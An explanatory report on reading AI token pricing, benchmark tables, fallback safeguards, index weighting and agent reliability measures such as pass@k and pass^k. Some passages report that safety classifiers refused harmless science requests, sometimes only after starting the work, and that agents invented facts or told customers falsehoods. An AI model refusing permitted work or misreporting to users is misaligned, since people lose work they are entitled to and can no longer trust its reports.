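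The cost is uncertain even for a single model and a single question. Chen and colleagues sent each of 60 mathematics problems to three models six times. The longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest on average, and 9.7 times as many in the most extreme case. Predicting the cost of a call from the length of the prompt, which a buyer can count for free, worked no better than guessing the model's average cost every time. Using the five most similar earlier questions to make the prediction reduced the average error by 23 percent.

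Random variation in cost between calls largely averages out for a company that makes 10,000 calls a day, so it needs only a good estimate of the mean. The variation matters much more to someone who starts a few long, expensive jobs a week. Differences in cost between models don't average out for either buyer, and a list price is supposed to convey those differences.

But when list prices are far apart, differences in token use may not be enough to reverse which model costs more. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) compared a large and a small model as agents on 40 tasks. The large model used so few tokens that it would have cost about as little as the small one at equal rates. Its rates were nearly six times as high, however, so it still cost much more, at $0.035 to $0.041 per task. Chen and colleagues' eight models included many pairs with closer prices, where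 reversals are easier.

### What agents spend tokens on

An agent's input can cost more than its reasoning. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. The agents used more than a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code, and most of the cost came from input, even with caching. In the most expensive runs, the agent repeatedly opened and edited the same files. These runs were no more likely to succeed than runs of middling cost.

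Some models use more tokens than others. On the same problems, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. The ordering was much the same on the 230 problems that every model solved, so the gap wasn't just due to some models attempting harder problems. All the models tended to use more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved, but GPT-5's increase was under half a million and Kimi K2's was about two million. A buyer who tested only on easy tasks would miss that difference and would pay most for the tasks that fail.

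Judging the difficulty of a job doesn't help much either. Professional developers had estimated how long each problem would take a person. Nearly 7 percent of the problems they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour. Bai and colleagues also asked the models to predict their own token use before starting. The predictions were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was at best 0.39. Buyers who relied on an agent's own quote would therefore tend to underestimate the cost, although they could still use it to judge which of two jobs will probably cost more.

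Bai and colleagues report that the most expensive of four runs of the same task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, though in extreme cases runs can differ by a factor of 30. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a spread of only 1.34 times when agents repeated an identical coding task, and concluded that the distribution of costs can be predicted at little expense. Both studies used problems from the same benchmark, so the size of the variation is unsettled. A buyer may be able to forecast a month's spending fairly well, but not the cost of a single job.

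### Paying for more effort than a task needs

The effort setting adds further error because the same list price applies at every level. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at different effort levels on four benchmarks. To isolate waste, they looked only at tasks that a model solved at every level, where more effort could not have made success more likely. In the most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

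GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, provides a more typical figure. Its average cost per software problem rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest level tested. Reasoning accounted for only part of the increase. The model also made 28 calls per task instead of 15, and the charge for input rose from $0.17 to $0.60. Switching reasoning off could also raise costs by increasing the number of calls. GPT-5.6 Luna, a related model, cost more than four times as much with reasoning off as at low effort, because it averaged 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

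These figures describe easy tasks, and on harder ones higher effort often produces more solutions. Sun and colleagues also ran each agent task only once at each effort level, so individual results are noisy. Most of them work for Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), and a warning against buying too much reasoning doesn't obviously serve the company's commercial interest.

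Sun and colleagues call effort a credence good, the economists' term for something whose value buyers can't judge even after using it. After a car repair, for example, a driver whose car now works may never learn whether it needed the new part. Printer owners, by contrast, eventually discover what ink costs. An AI customer sees the bill for a task at high effort, but not the smaller bill that low effort might have produced. Experience should weaken shrouding over time, but AI customers learn less from it unless they run the same task at several effort levels.

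Customers can partly remedy this by starting at the lowest level and moving up only after a check shows that the answer is wrong. They then solve at least as many tasks as they would at the highest level, and they pay less for most of the proprietary models tested. This requires a reliable check, though. Software often comes with tests that can serve as one, but a market analysis or a legal memo usually doesn't, so someone has to pay to have it checked.

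### Cost per correct answer

A cheap call is poor value if its answer is wrong. One way to account for this is to divide the total bill, including failed calls, by the number of correct answers. *The Price of Thinking* does this for 30 problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, using July 2026 prices.

| Model and effort | Correct answers | Mean cost per call | Cost per correct answer | Median call | Most expensive call |
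|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, default | 28 of 30 | $0.023 | $0.025 | $0.018 | $0.089 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, default | 137 of 150 | $0.070 | $0.077 | $0.041 | $0.533 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, "high" | 139 of 150 | $0.080 | $0.087 | $0.042 | $0.587 |
| Claude Fable 5, default | 30 of 30 | $0.216 | $0.216 | $0.105 | $1.989 |

All the models were right more than 90 percent of the time, so the cost per correct answer is close to the cost per call. If a model were right only a quarter of the time, its cost per correct answer would be four times its cost per call. Fable 5 made no mistakes, but each of its correct answers cost almost nine times as much as one from Terra.

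The last two columns are more worrying for anyone setting a budget. Fable 5's most expensive call cost 19 times as much as its median call and made up about 31 percent of the total cost of all 30 problems. A developer who tried a few problems and saw typical costs of ten cents per problem would have budgeted about half of what the full set cost.

On one problem, Sonnet 5 at "high" gave wrong answers that cost less than a tenth of a cent each and one correct answer that cost 39 cents. This case was picked after the results were known, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But the cheapest calls in a log are not necessarily efficient, because their answers may be wrong.

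The study's main comparison is between the two Sonnet 5 rows. Anthropic documents "high" as that model's default, so both rows should describe the same level of effort. Requesting "high" explicitly nevertheless cost about a cent more per call, with a 95 percent interval from 0.2 to 2 cents. Accuracy was 1.3 percentage points higher, with an interval from 2.7 points lower to 4.7 points higher, so the results don't establish whether accuracy differed. The median costs were almost equal, so the cost gap came from a minority of expensive calls. The explicit request went out first in every pair, so the order or the state of the service at the time may explain some of the difference.

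### Can buyers check the token count?

Buyers can recount the tokens in the visible text they are billed for, but not in the hidden reasoning. For its main session of 360 calls, *The Price of Thinking* recalculated the charges from the token counts that Anthropic and OpenAI had reported, and the totals matched the companies' billing dashboards to the cent. This is good evidence that the companies calculated the charges correctly from the reported counts, but it can't show that the counts were right.

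Outsiders also can't easily judge whether a token count is plausible. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* reports an attempt to use small neural networks to predict the length of the reasoning produced by DeepSeek's R1, an open model. On four kinds of question, the predictions came within 25 percent of the true length only 20 to 29 percent of the time. The paper also lists legitimate reasons for vendors to hide reasoning: the reasoning is long and messy, and competitors could use it to copy the model.

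Billing by the token gives a dishonest vendor a reason to misreport token counts. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is possible even when the customer can see all the text, because a model can build the same word from different tokens. A vendor whose model wrote "Damascus" as two tokens could report four shorter ones and double the charge for the same word, while its own costs hardly change. Requiring vendors to disclose more about how a model generated its text would make such misreporting harder, but the paper finds that it could still be profitable.

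Their solution is to charge by the character. A word has the same number of characters however the vendor splits it into tokens, so the vendor would earn nothing by misreporting tokens. It could set the price per character to keep its average profit margin. This works for text the customer can see, but for hidden reasoning the customer would have to trust the vendor's character count instead of its token count.

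Independent audits are another possibility. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents one in which a trusted outsider queries a vendor repeatedly until misreporting shows up in the statistics. However, *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that a dishonest vendor can defeat audits that rely on the vendor's own evidence.

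These papers concern what a vendor could do, and none presents evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google overcharges anyone. The closest thing to field evidence is about third-party resellers. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, a separate team, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tested 15 anonymous services that offered OpenAI models and flagged 7 for responses that looked artificially long. That is many more than the test's error rate in the laboratory would suggest. But the researchers couldn't see how the services worked, and they say the result is not conclusive evidence of deliberate manipulation.

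Some evidence also counts against the idea that vendors pad their reasoning. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to ten times as many on simple factual questions. If hiding the reasoning led vendors to inflate the token count, one might expect closed models to use more tokens. The comparison covers older models and can't rule out padding by any particular vendor. Still, vendors have reason to keep reasoning short if their computing power is limited or they want their service to be fast.

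### Subscriptions and published task costs

Subscribers usually pay a fixed fee for a limited amount of use instead of paying by the token, so what each task costs them depends on the limit. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* gives the example of Manus, an agent service that in 2025 sold 1,900 credits for $19 a month, enough for two or three complex tasks, with a further 300 credits refreshed daily. Subscribers could not easily tell what a given task cost. If a vendor lowers such a limit without changing the advertised price, every task becomes more expensive.

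Artificial Analysis's cost-per-task figures are much more useful to API customers than a price per token because they include the effect of reasoning and repeated turns. But they are averages over one firm's selection of tasks, and the figures for Fable 5.2 and Astra are both for maximum effort.

There is less evidence that vendors compete on cost per task. Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2 advertises a cut in token prices from the $10 and $50 it charged for the previous version. The page lists scores on 14 benchmarks without their costs, though it does recommend another model, Claude Opus 5.5, for most everyday work. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra also gives rates but no task costs. OpenAI could point out that Astra costs less than a quarter as much per task as Fable 5.2, but that would invite customers to look at the rest of the ranking, where Artificial Analysis describes Astra as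 particularly expensive for a model in its price class.

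## What exactly does a published benchmark score describe?

A table on Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2 lists a score of 76.3 percent under the model's name for CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test. The score belongs to Mythos 5.2, a version with looser safeguards for approved users, so Fable 5.2 customers won't get that performance. If they ask for similar work in one of Anthropic's applications, a safeguard will probably flag the request and send it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that isn't in the table.

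A benchmark score describes one configuration, and buyers need to know which one before they can use the score to predict their own results. Anthropic prints "Mythos 5.2" under the number, which makes the claim true but doesn't identify the configuration.

### The table for Claude Fable 5.2

The table compares Fable 5.2 with two other Claude models, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 14 benchmarks. According to the notes below it, unless a row is labeled otherwise, every model ran at its highest available effort and the Claude models ran with safeguards on. Six of the 14 rows have such a label.

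| Benchmark | Score in the Fable 5.2 column | Configurations behind the row |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1% | Fable 5.2 and 5.1 at "xhigh", one level below "max"; Gemini at "medium"; the others at their highest |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 41.3% | Fable 5.2 at "high", the others at their highest |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research) | 74.6% | Fable 5.2, with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 beside it |
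| CyScenarioBench | 76.3% | Mythos 5.2; different tasks for each lab |
| CVE Rediscovery (software flaws) | 89.6% | Mythos 5.2; Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
| Protein design | 85.1% | Mythos 5.2; Opus 5.5 without safeguards |

These exceptions don't always favour Anthropic. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 ran at a lower effort level than its rivals and still scored almost twice as high as any of them. Anthropic also published comparisons that Fable 5.2 lost. Gemini beat it on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows. On AA-Briefcase, which tests long business projects, Fable 5.2 leads when graders use a checklist, but Opus 5.5 leads on Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons.

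The Google figure on FrontierCode is harder to interpret because the effort settings differ. Gemini scored 41.1 percent at medium effort, and OpenAI's Astra scored 42.8 percent at its highest. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Astra scores 57 at "max" and 52 at "medium". If Gemini gains even roughly as much from extra effort on coding, it would beat Astra at equal settings.

Whether the notes count as disclosure depends on what a reader can do with them. A label printed inside a cell is hard to miss, but the note about CyScenarioBench is one of two footnotes marked with daggers, and it removes the reason for including the row. If each lab's models attempted different tasks, nobody can tell whether Mythos 5.2's 76.3 percent is better than the 61 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. Some readers will presumably compare the scores anyway, though there is no good evidence on how many.

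The note about effort is clear, but it doesn't help a customer who uses another setting, because the page has no scores for the other settings. Scores can differ a lot between settings. Astra's default is "medium", so a customer who never changes it gets a model that scores 52 and takes 6.6 minutes per task instead of 19.2. At "low", the score is 43. Vendors often have these figures already. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, plots results on an earlier version of FrontierCode at each effort level. Putting them on a product page would cost very little, which is the condition Gabaix and Laibson set for calling an attribute shrouded.

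### Attempts, harnesses and test conditions

According to the same system card, Anthropic's standard configuration was to run Mythos 5 at "max" effort and average five trials for each score. The average estimates how often a single attempt succeeds, while reporting the best of five would give a higher number.

Some tests depart from this standard. For a mathematics olympiad, Anthropic averaged ten attempts per problem. For ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled file, it ran one to five attempts per task, after dropping 34 of the 200 tasks because the original programs failed too many of the hidden tests. On BrowseComp, a web research test, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent as a single agent and 93.3 percent as a team of agents. On the longest version of GraphWalks, a test of finding connections in very long texts, Mythos 5 scored up to 97.5 percent, but Anthropic notes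 that outsiders can't reproduce this through the public API because the problems exceed its length limit.

Comparisons between companies also depend on the harness. Anthropic changed the harness it uses for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, because the old one timed out 2.7 times as often at one effort level. In the new harness, GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent when the benchmark's maintainer ran it and 83 percent when Anthropic did. It scored 83.4 percent in OpenAI's own harness. Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, so it led by about 1 to 3 points, depending on which GPT-5.5 score is used. Anthropic's summary table uses 83.4 percent, the score most favorable to OpenAI. Anthropic had no result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in the new harness, so it used the model's best score on the public leaderboard, 70.7 percent, which came from Google's harness.

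A harness can make a much bigger difference than this. OpenAI reported at launch that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. The organisation behind the test noted that this run used OpenAI's own harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, and the run cost $26,000 instead of $19,000. Both scores are genuine, but a customer who builds with similar tools might get results close to the higher score, while one who sends plain requests will probably get results nearer the lower one.

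OpenAI also reported that Astra solved 99.2 percent of tasks in a reverse-engineering test "within four attempts". A model that succeeded on 70 percent of single attempts would reach that figure if its attempts were independent, so the figure does not measure how often the first attempt succeeds.

### When a different model answers

The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the clearest case of customers receiving something other than the model they chose. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests for dangerous topics.

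Anthropic said it added safeguards to Fable 5 partly because a model this capable could make cyberattacks easier and cheaper. In biology, the same skill can serve both medicine and weapons. Without special training, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised ones at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic concluded that blocking a narrow set of questions about bioweapons might no longer be enough, so it had Opus 4.8 answer most biology and chemistry requests instead of Fable 5. It also wanted to stop competitors from training models on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that the classifiers would catch harmless requests, and said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner.

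The response a customer received after a flag depended on how they reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice of the switch. Through the API, the default was a refusal, and developers had to set up any retry on another model themselves. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal comes back as a normal response, not an error, so a program that checks only for errors could miss it. In Claude Code, the switch appeared in a separate log entry.

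A flag can also come late. LatchBio, which publishes biology benchmarks, found that on most of its tests the newer Fable 5.1 usually refused after starting the analysis. In the median such case, it had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens.

Testers therefore had to decide whose answers to count. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), an independent tester's results page, describes running the model with Opus 4.8 as a fallback because the API refused so many questions about biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports Vals AI's scores under both rules:

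| | Opus 4.8's answers included | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, overall | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. Fable 5 itself answered 110 of the 198 questions correctly, or 55.56 percent. Opus 4.8 supplied the other 37.6 percentage points of the higher score, or two out of every five correct answers credited to Fable 5. Which score is relevant depends on the user. A student using the app would get correct answers about 93 percent of the time, though many would come from Opus 4.8, while a developer who had not set up a fallback would get them about 56 percent of the time.

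Anthropic's system card gives no GPQA score for Fable 5. It gives 94.1 percent for Mythos 5 and explains in general terms that Fable 5 performs like Opus 4.8 when the classifiers trigger. A careful reader could have worked out roughly what an app user would get, but not how often a developer would get a refusal.

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its launch, with the fallback to Opus 4.8 on, and ranked it first with a score of 64.9. The fallback occurred on about 8 percent of tasks, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53 percent and passed 9 percent of the questions to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored a little under 46 percent on the whole exam. If it did about as well on the questions passed to it, it contributed roughly 4 of the 53 points, and Fable 5 would have come first without them.

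Results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks, were less favourable. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8 percent on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6 percent on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. GPT-5.5 scored 23.8 percent on the first group and 24.0 percent overall, so the diverted tasks were probably not much harder, and the drop came mainly from the change of model. Fable 5's combined rate was 22.0 percent. Testers also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of tasks, but at that share the combined rate would be about 21 percent. The figures may cover somewhat different sets of tasks.

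Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. That is compatible with Anthropic's statement that the safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average. If biologists accounted for 4 percent of sessions and always set off the classifiers, and nobody else ever did, the average would be 4 percent, even though the rate would be 100 percent for biologists and zero for everyone else.

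Anthropic announced this fallback near the top of its launch post, so it is a poor example of a hidden tradeoff. A closer example is a safeguard against helping rival developers build large language models. The original system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said this safeguard would limit the model's effectiveness and "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. The company had disclosed the policy, but customers couldn't tell when it applied to them. After protests, Anthropic made the safeguard visible within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff", it told Wired in a statement quoted in Willison's (2026) blog post, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

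Safeguards can also change while the product's name stays the same. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to Opus 4.8 one day but got a normal answer soon afterwards. Later that summer, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and then restored it with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the restored version scored 54.8 percent on APEX-SWE, its software engineering benchmark, about 10 points lower than in June. On APEX-Agents, which covers professional services, it solved 243 of 480 tasks, compared with 246 before. The June scores would therefore have misled someone using the restored version for debugging, but they were still a good guide for consulting work.

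### How an average hides a collapse

Mercor's two software categories show how averaging can obscure a large drop in one category. Fable 5's score for integration work fell from 61.33 to 59.33 percent, while its score for diagnosing faults from system records fell 19.3 points, from 69.67 to 50.33 percent. The overall score is the average of the two, so it fell 10.7 points. With ten equally weighted categories, the 19.3-point drop alone would have lowered the overall score by 1.9 points.

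In general, when one component of an index changes,

change in index = weight of component × change in component.

Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell by 37.62 points when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The Vals Index gives GPQA a weight of zero and doesn't measure the science knowledge that Fable 5 was refusing to use, so the overall score changed by only 0.22 points. That change must have come from refusals on other tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPQA a weight of 6 percent when it revised its index in June, so the same fall would have lowered that index by 2.3 points.

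The same thing happened in September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that counting fallback answers as failures lowered the new model's index score from 67.87 to 66.85 percent. Terminal-Bench, which made up about an eighth of the index, fell by 6 points and accounted for three quarters of the drop. On SRE Bench, which is outside the index, older models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks, and the same change in scoring lowered the result from 22.90 to 10.69 percent.

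An index can also hide weak results that have nothing to do with refusals. Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) weights four sectors by their share of the American economy:

index = (8.0 × finance + 5.6 × coding + 1.2 × law + 0.5 × tax) / 15.3

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the index with 70.06 percent. On tax, it scores 32.1 percent, while third-place Gemini 4 Neon scores 54.9 percent. On a test of long legal assignments, it scores 5.0 percent, while sixth-place Gemini 4 Argon scores 27.1 percent. If Fable 5.2 got every tax question wrong, its index score would fall by only 1.05 points and it would stay in the top three.

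Vals AI calls its weighting a "vast oversimplification" and publishes the component scores beside the total. The ranking depends heavily on the weights. If the four sectors counted equally, Gemini 4 Neon would lead with about 59 percent, and Fable 5.2 would be eighth of the 15 models with published component scores. The current weights may suit a bank that wants help with financial models and code, but an accounting firm would be better served by the tax score than by the total.

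### Why an index score changes when the model has not

Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026. A week after the model's launch, Artificial Analysis revised the index, and Fable 5's score fell to 60. The revision replaced three tests with harder or updated versions, removed one that the best models had nearly mastered, and gave more weight to agent tasks. Fable 5.2 now scores 65, and comparing that with Fable 5's original score would wrongly suggest that Anthropic had made almost no progress.

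In a further revision in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade some of the answers, and scores rose slightly. The current version's methodology gives a quarter of the weight to each of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and no longer includes GPQA. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 when it came out in September and 57 on the current version.

Vals AI's index shows an even larger shift. Fable 5 scored 75.15 percent on its launch day, and the same results page later listed it at 66.54 percent. Between May and October, Vals AI changed the index six times. It added tax, switched to a much harder version of Terminal-Bench, and brought back law, which it had dropped in May because the old test no longer separated the models.

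Testers have good reasons to do this. If every leading model scores 95 percent on a test, it can't help anyone choose between them. But a score means little unless you know which version of the index it came from. If a company had written "at least 64 on the Intelligence Index" into a contract in early June, Fable 5 would no longer have qualified by the middle of the month, although nobody had changed the model.

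Some scores also depend on which other models are in the comparison. AA-Briefcase makes up 15 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and its Elo ratings can shift as more models are added. To keep the index stable, Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model. It then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,785 becomes 64 percent and contributes 9.6 points to the index. The rating on the website can still change, so a reader who recalculates the index from the published figures may get a slightly different answer, as Raschka, who maintains a guide to the index, points out.

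To compare models released more than two years apart, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimated a common scale from Artificial Analysis' individual test results. They didn't use its composite index because the scale changes with every revision. A buyer can get much of the same benefit by comparing only scores from the same version of an index.

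### Relative claims without a starting rate

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra for businesses describes an internal test of difficult computer tasks, such as those where a model might delete data or expose confidential information. OpenAI found that unintended outcomes were 89 percent rarer with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 74.7 percent rarer than with Claude Fable 5.1. The announcement doesn't give the rate of unintended outcomes for any of the three models.

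An 89 percent reduction leaves 11 percent of the original rate, whatever that was. Together, the two percentages imply that Fable 5.1's rate was about 43 percent of Sol's.

| If Sol's rate was | Fable 5.1's was | Astra's was | Astra's unintended outcomes in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.43% | 0.11% | about 1 |
| 20% | 8.7% | 2.2% | 22 |

In the first case, a company might let Astra work with only occasional checks. In the second, it would probably want a person to approve anything that could delete data, even though Astra has 178 fewer unintended outcomes per 1,000 tasks than Sol, compared with 9 fewer in the first case.

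The figures suggest that the test was not tiny. If OpenAI gave every model the same number of tasks and counted the unintended outcomes, Astra must have had at least 19 of them, because no smaller count yields a reduction of 74.7 percent. The rate is still unknown, since 19 could be out of 200 tasks or 20,000.

OpenAI could have reported the rates as well as the relative change, with a sentence explaining that the rates are not a forecast for ordinary office work. Leaving them out is defensible, because OpenAI chose the hardest scenarios it could, so the rates in the test are probably much higher than in ordinary work and a customer might misread them. But the relative reduction may not carry over to ordinary work either.

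OpenAI must have known the rates to calculate the percentages, and printing them would have taken almost no effort. The omission is therefore closer to a shrouded attribute than most of the notes in Anthropic's table are, although a reader who knows to ask "89 percent less than what?" can see that a number is missing. OpenAI's reasons are unknown. In the same announcement, OpenAI promises a "lower cost per task" without saying what any task costs.

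## How reliable is an agent with a given success rate?

A company can't tell from an agent's success rate alone how consistently it completes the same task. On Thinkingbox, a benchmark of office work, GPT-6 Astra has a success rate of 58 percent, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a rate of 57 percent. Each model attempted all 507 tasks 20 times. Astra completed 231 tasks every time, while Kimi K3 did so for only 68.

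### Three ways to count successes

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. Pass@k comes from tests of code-writing models, where a developer can generate several programs and keep one that works. τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer service agents, introduced pass^k because a customer usually gets only one attempt.

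If every attempt at a task has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts (pass@3), but a 34 percent chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3). Articles about agents often quote these two figures, which are calculated from an assumed 70 percent success rate rather than measured. The same agent can look nearly perfect or mostly unreliable depending on the measure, and the gap widens as the number of attempts grows.

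### Estimating reliability from a few runs

Nobody knows an agent's true chance of success on a task, so testers estimate it from c successes in n runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) sets out the standard estimators. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero when b is larger than a.

| Measure | Estimate for one task |
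|---|---|
| pass@1 | c/n |
| pass@k | 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) |
| pass^k | C(c, k)/C(n, k) |

Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs out of ten, and only one of them picks the eight successes, so the estimate of pass^8, the chance that eight runs all succeed, is 1/45, or 2.2 percent. The shortcut of raising the observed rate to the eighth power gives 16.8 percent, more than seven times as much.

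The two methods treat the ten runs differently. The combinatorial estimator uses each run at most once. The shortcut is equivalent to drawing eight runs with replacement, so it can count the same success several times and never draw a failure. Imagine that the agent's true rate really is 80 percent, which makes its true pass^8 16.8 percent, and that a tester repeats the ten-run experiment many times:

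| Successes in ten runs | How often this happens | Combinatorial estimate | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| Average over all experiments | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The combinatorial estimator is right on average, while the shortcut is about 12 points too high because taking the eighth power magnifies lucky results more than unlucky ones. But the combinatorial estimate from one set of ten runs is close to useless, since it jumps from 2 to 20 to 100 percent as the number of successes rises from eight to nine to ten. It becomes informative when a tester averages it over hundreds of tasks, because the errors largely cancel, though averaging doesn't remove the shortcut's bias.

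Testers also have to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging, because averaging the success rates first and then raising that average to the power k can give a very different answer.

### Two agents that both succeed 60 percent of the time

Agent A always succeeds on the same 60 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest. Agent B has a 60 percent chance on every task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
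|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@20 | 60% | over 99.99% |
| pass^20 | 60% | about 0.004% |

These agents have the same headline success rate, but their chances of succeeding 20 times in a row differ by a factor of more than 16,000. Raising 0.6 to the twentieth power gives the correct probability for B but a far too low one for A.

Over 1,000 requests spread evenly across the tasks, both agents will fail about 400 times. A company can find out which tasks A fails on and give those to people, but it can't do this with B, whose failures are scattered across all the tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that approves the same refund request on three of five attempts. If two customers in identical circumstances get different answers, the airline may face legal trouble as well as complaints.

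Real agents fall somewhere in between. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 performed on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on each task in the last third, its overall success rate is 50 percent and its pass^20 is about 33 percent, far higher than the one in a million or so you would get by raising 0.5 to the twentieth power.

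### Twenty attempts at each of 507 tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox to measure this spread. The tasks come from five invented businesses: a retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm. In a typical task, an employee asks for access to an internal application, and the agent has to look up the employee's role, read the policy, ask for any missing information and update the right records. A second AI model plays the person making the request. The grader checks only whether the final state of the database matches the correct one, so an extra or misplaced change counts as a failure.

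The results for six of the 18 models were:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks always solved | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
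| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

Astra is close to Agent A. It gives the same result every time on three quarters of the tasks, including 147 that it never solves. Kimi K3 is more like Agent B, with mixed results on 408 tasks and only 31 that it never solves. But Kimi K3 is far steadier than a true Agent B, which at the same average rate would have about a 0.0015 percent chance of solving a given task twenty times in a row. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 also nearly tie on pass@1, but Opus 5 has almost twice as many tasks that it solves every time.

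Li and colleagues used the shortcut for pass^20 because the combinatorial estimator gives zero for any task with one failure in 20 runs, so it barely separates the weaker models. By that strict count, Kimi K3's pass^20 is 13.4 percent instead of the published 17.60, and Astra's is 45.6 percent instead of 46.89. Opus 5's published figure exactly matches its strict count, 241 out of 507, so the published results seem to mix the two methods. These six models rank the same under both methods.

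There are better reasons to be careful with the absolute numbers. Li and colleagues reconstructed the tasks from confidential business cases and don't claim that they represent office work in general. They ran most models at medium effort and counted system errors as failures. The simulated customer words its replies differently each time, so some of the variation comes from the customer. When two AI judges reviewed 19,390 of these replies, they flagged about 6 percent for inventing or contradicting facts, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. On 477 of the tasks, an agent that updated the records correctly and then told the customer something false would still pass.

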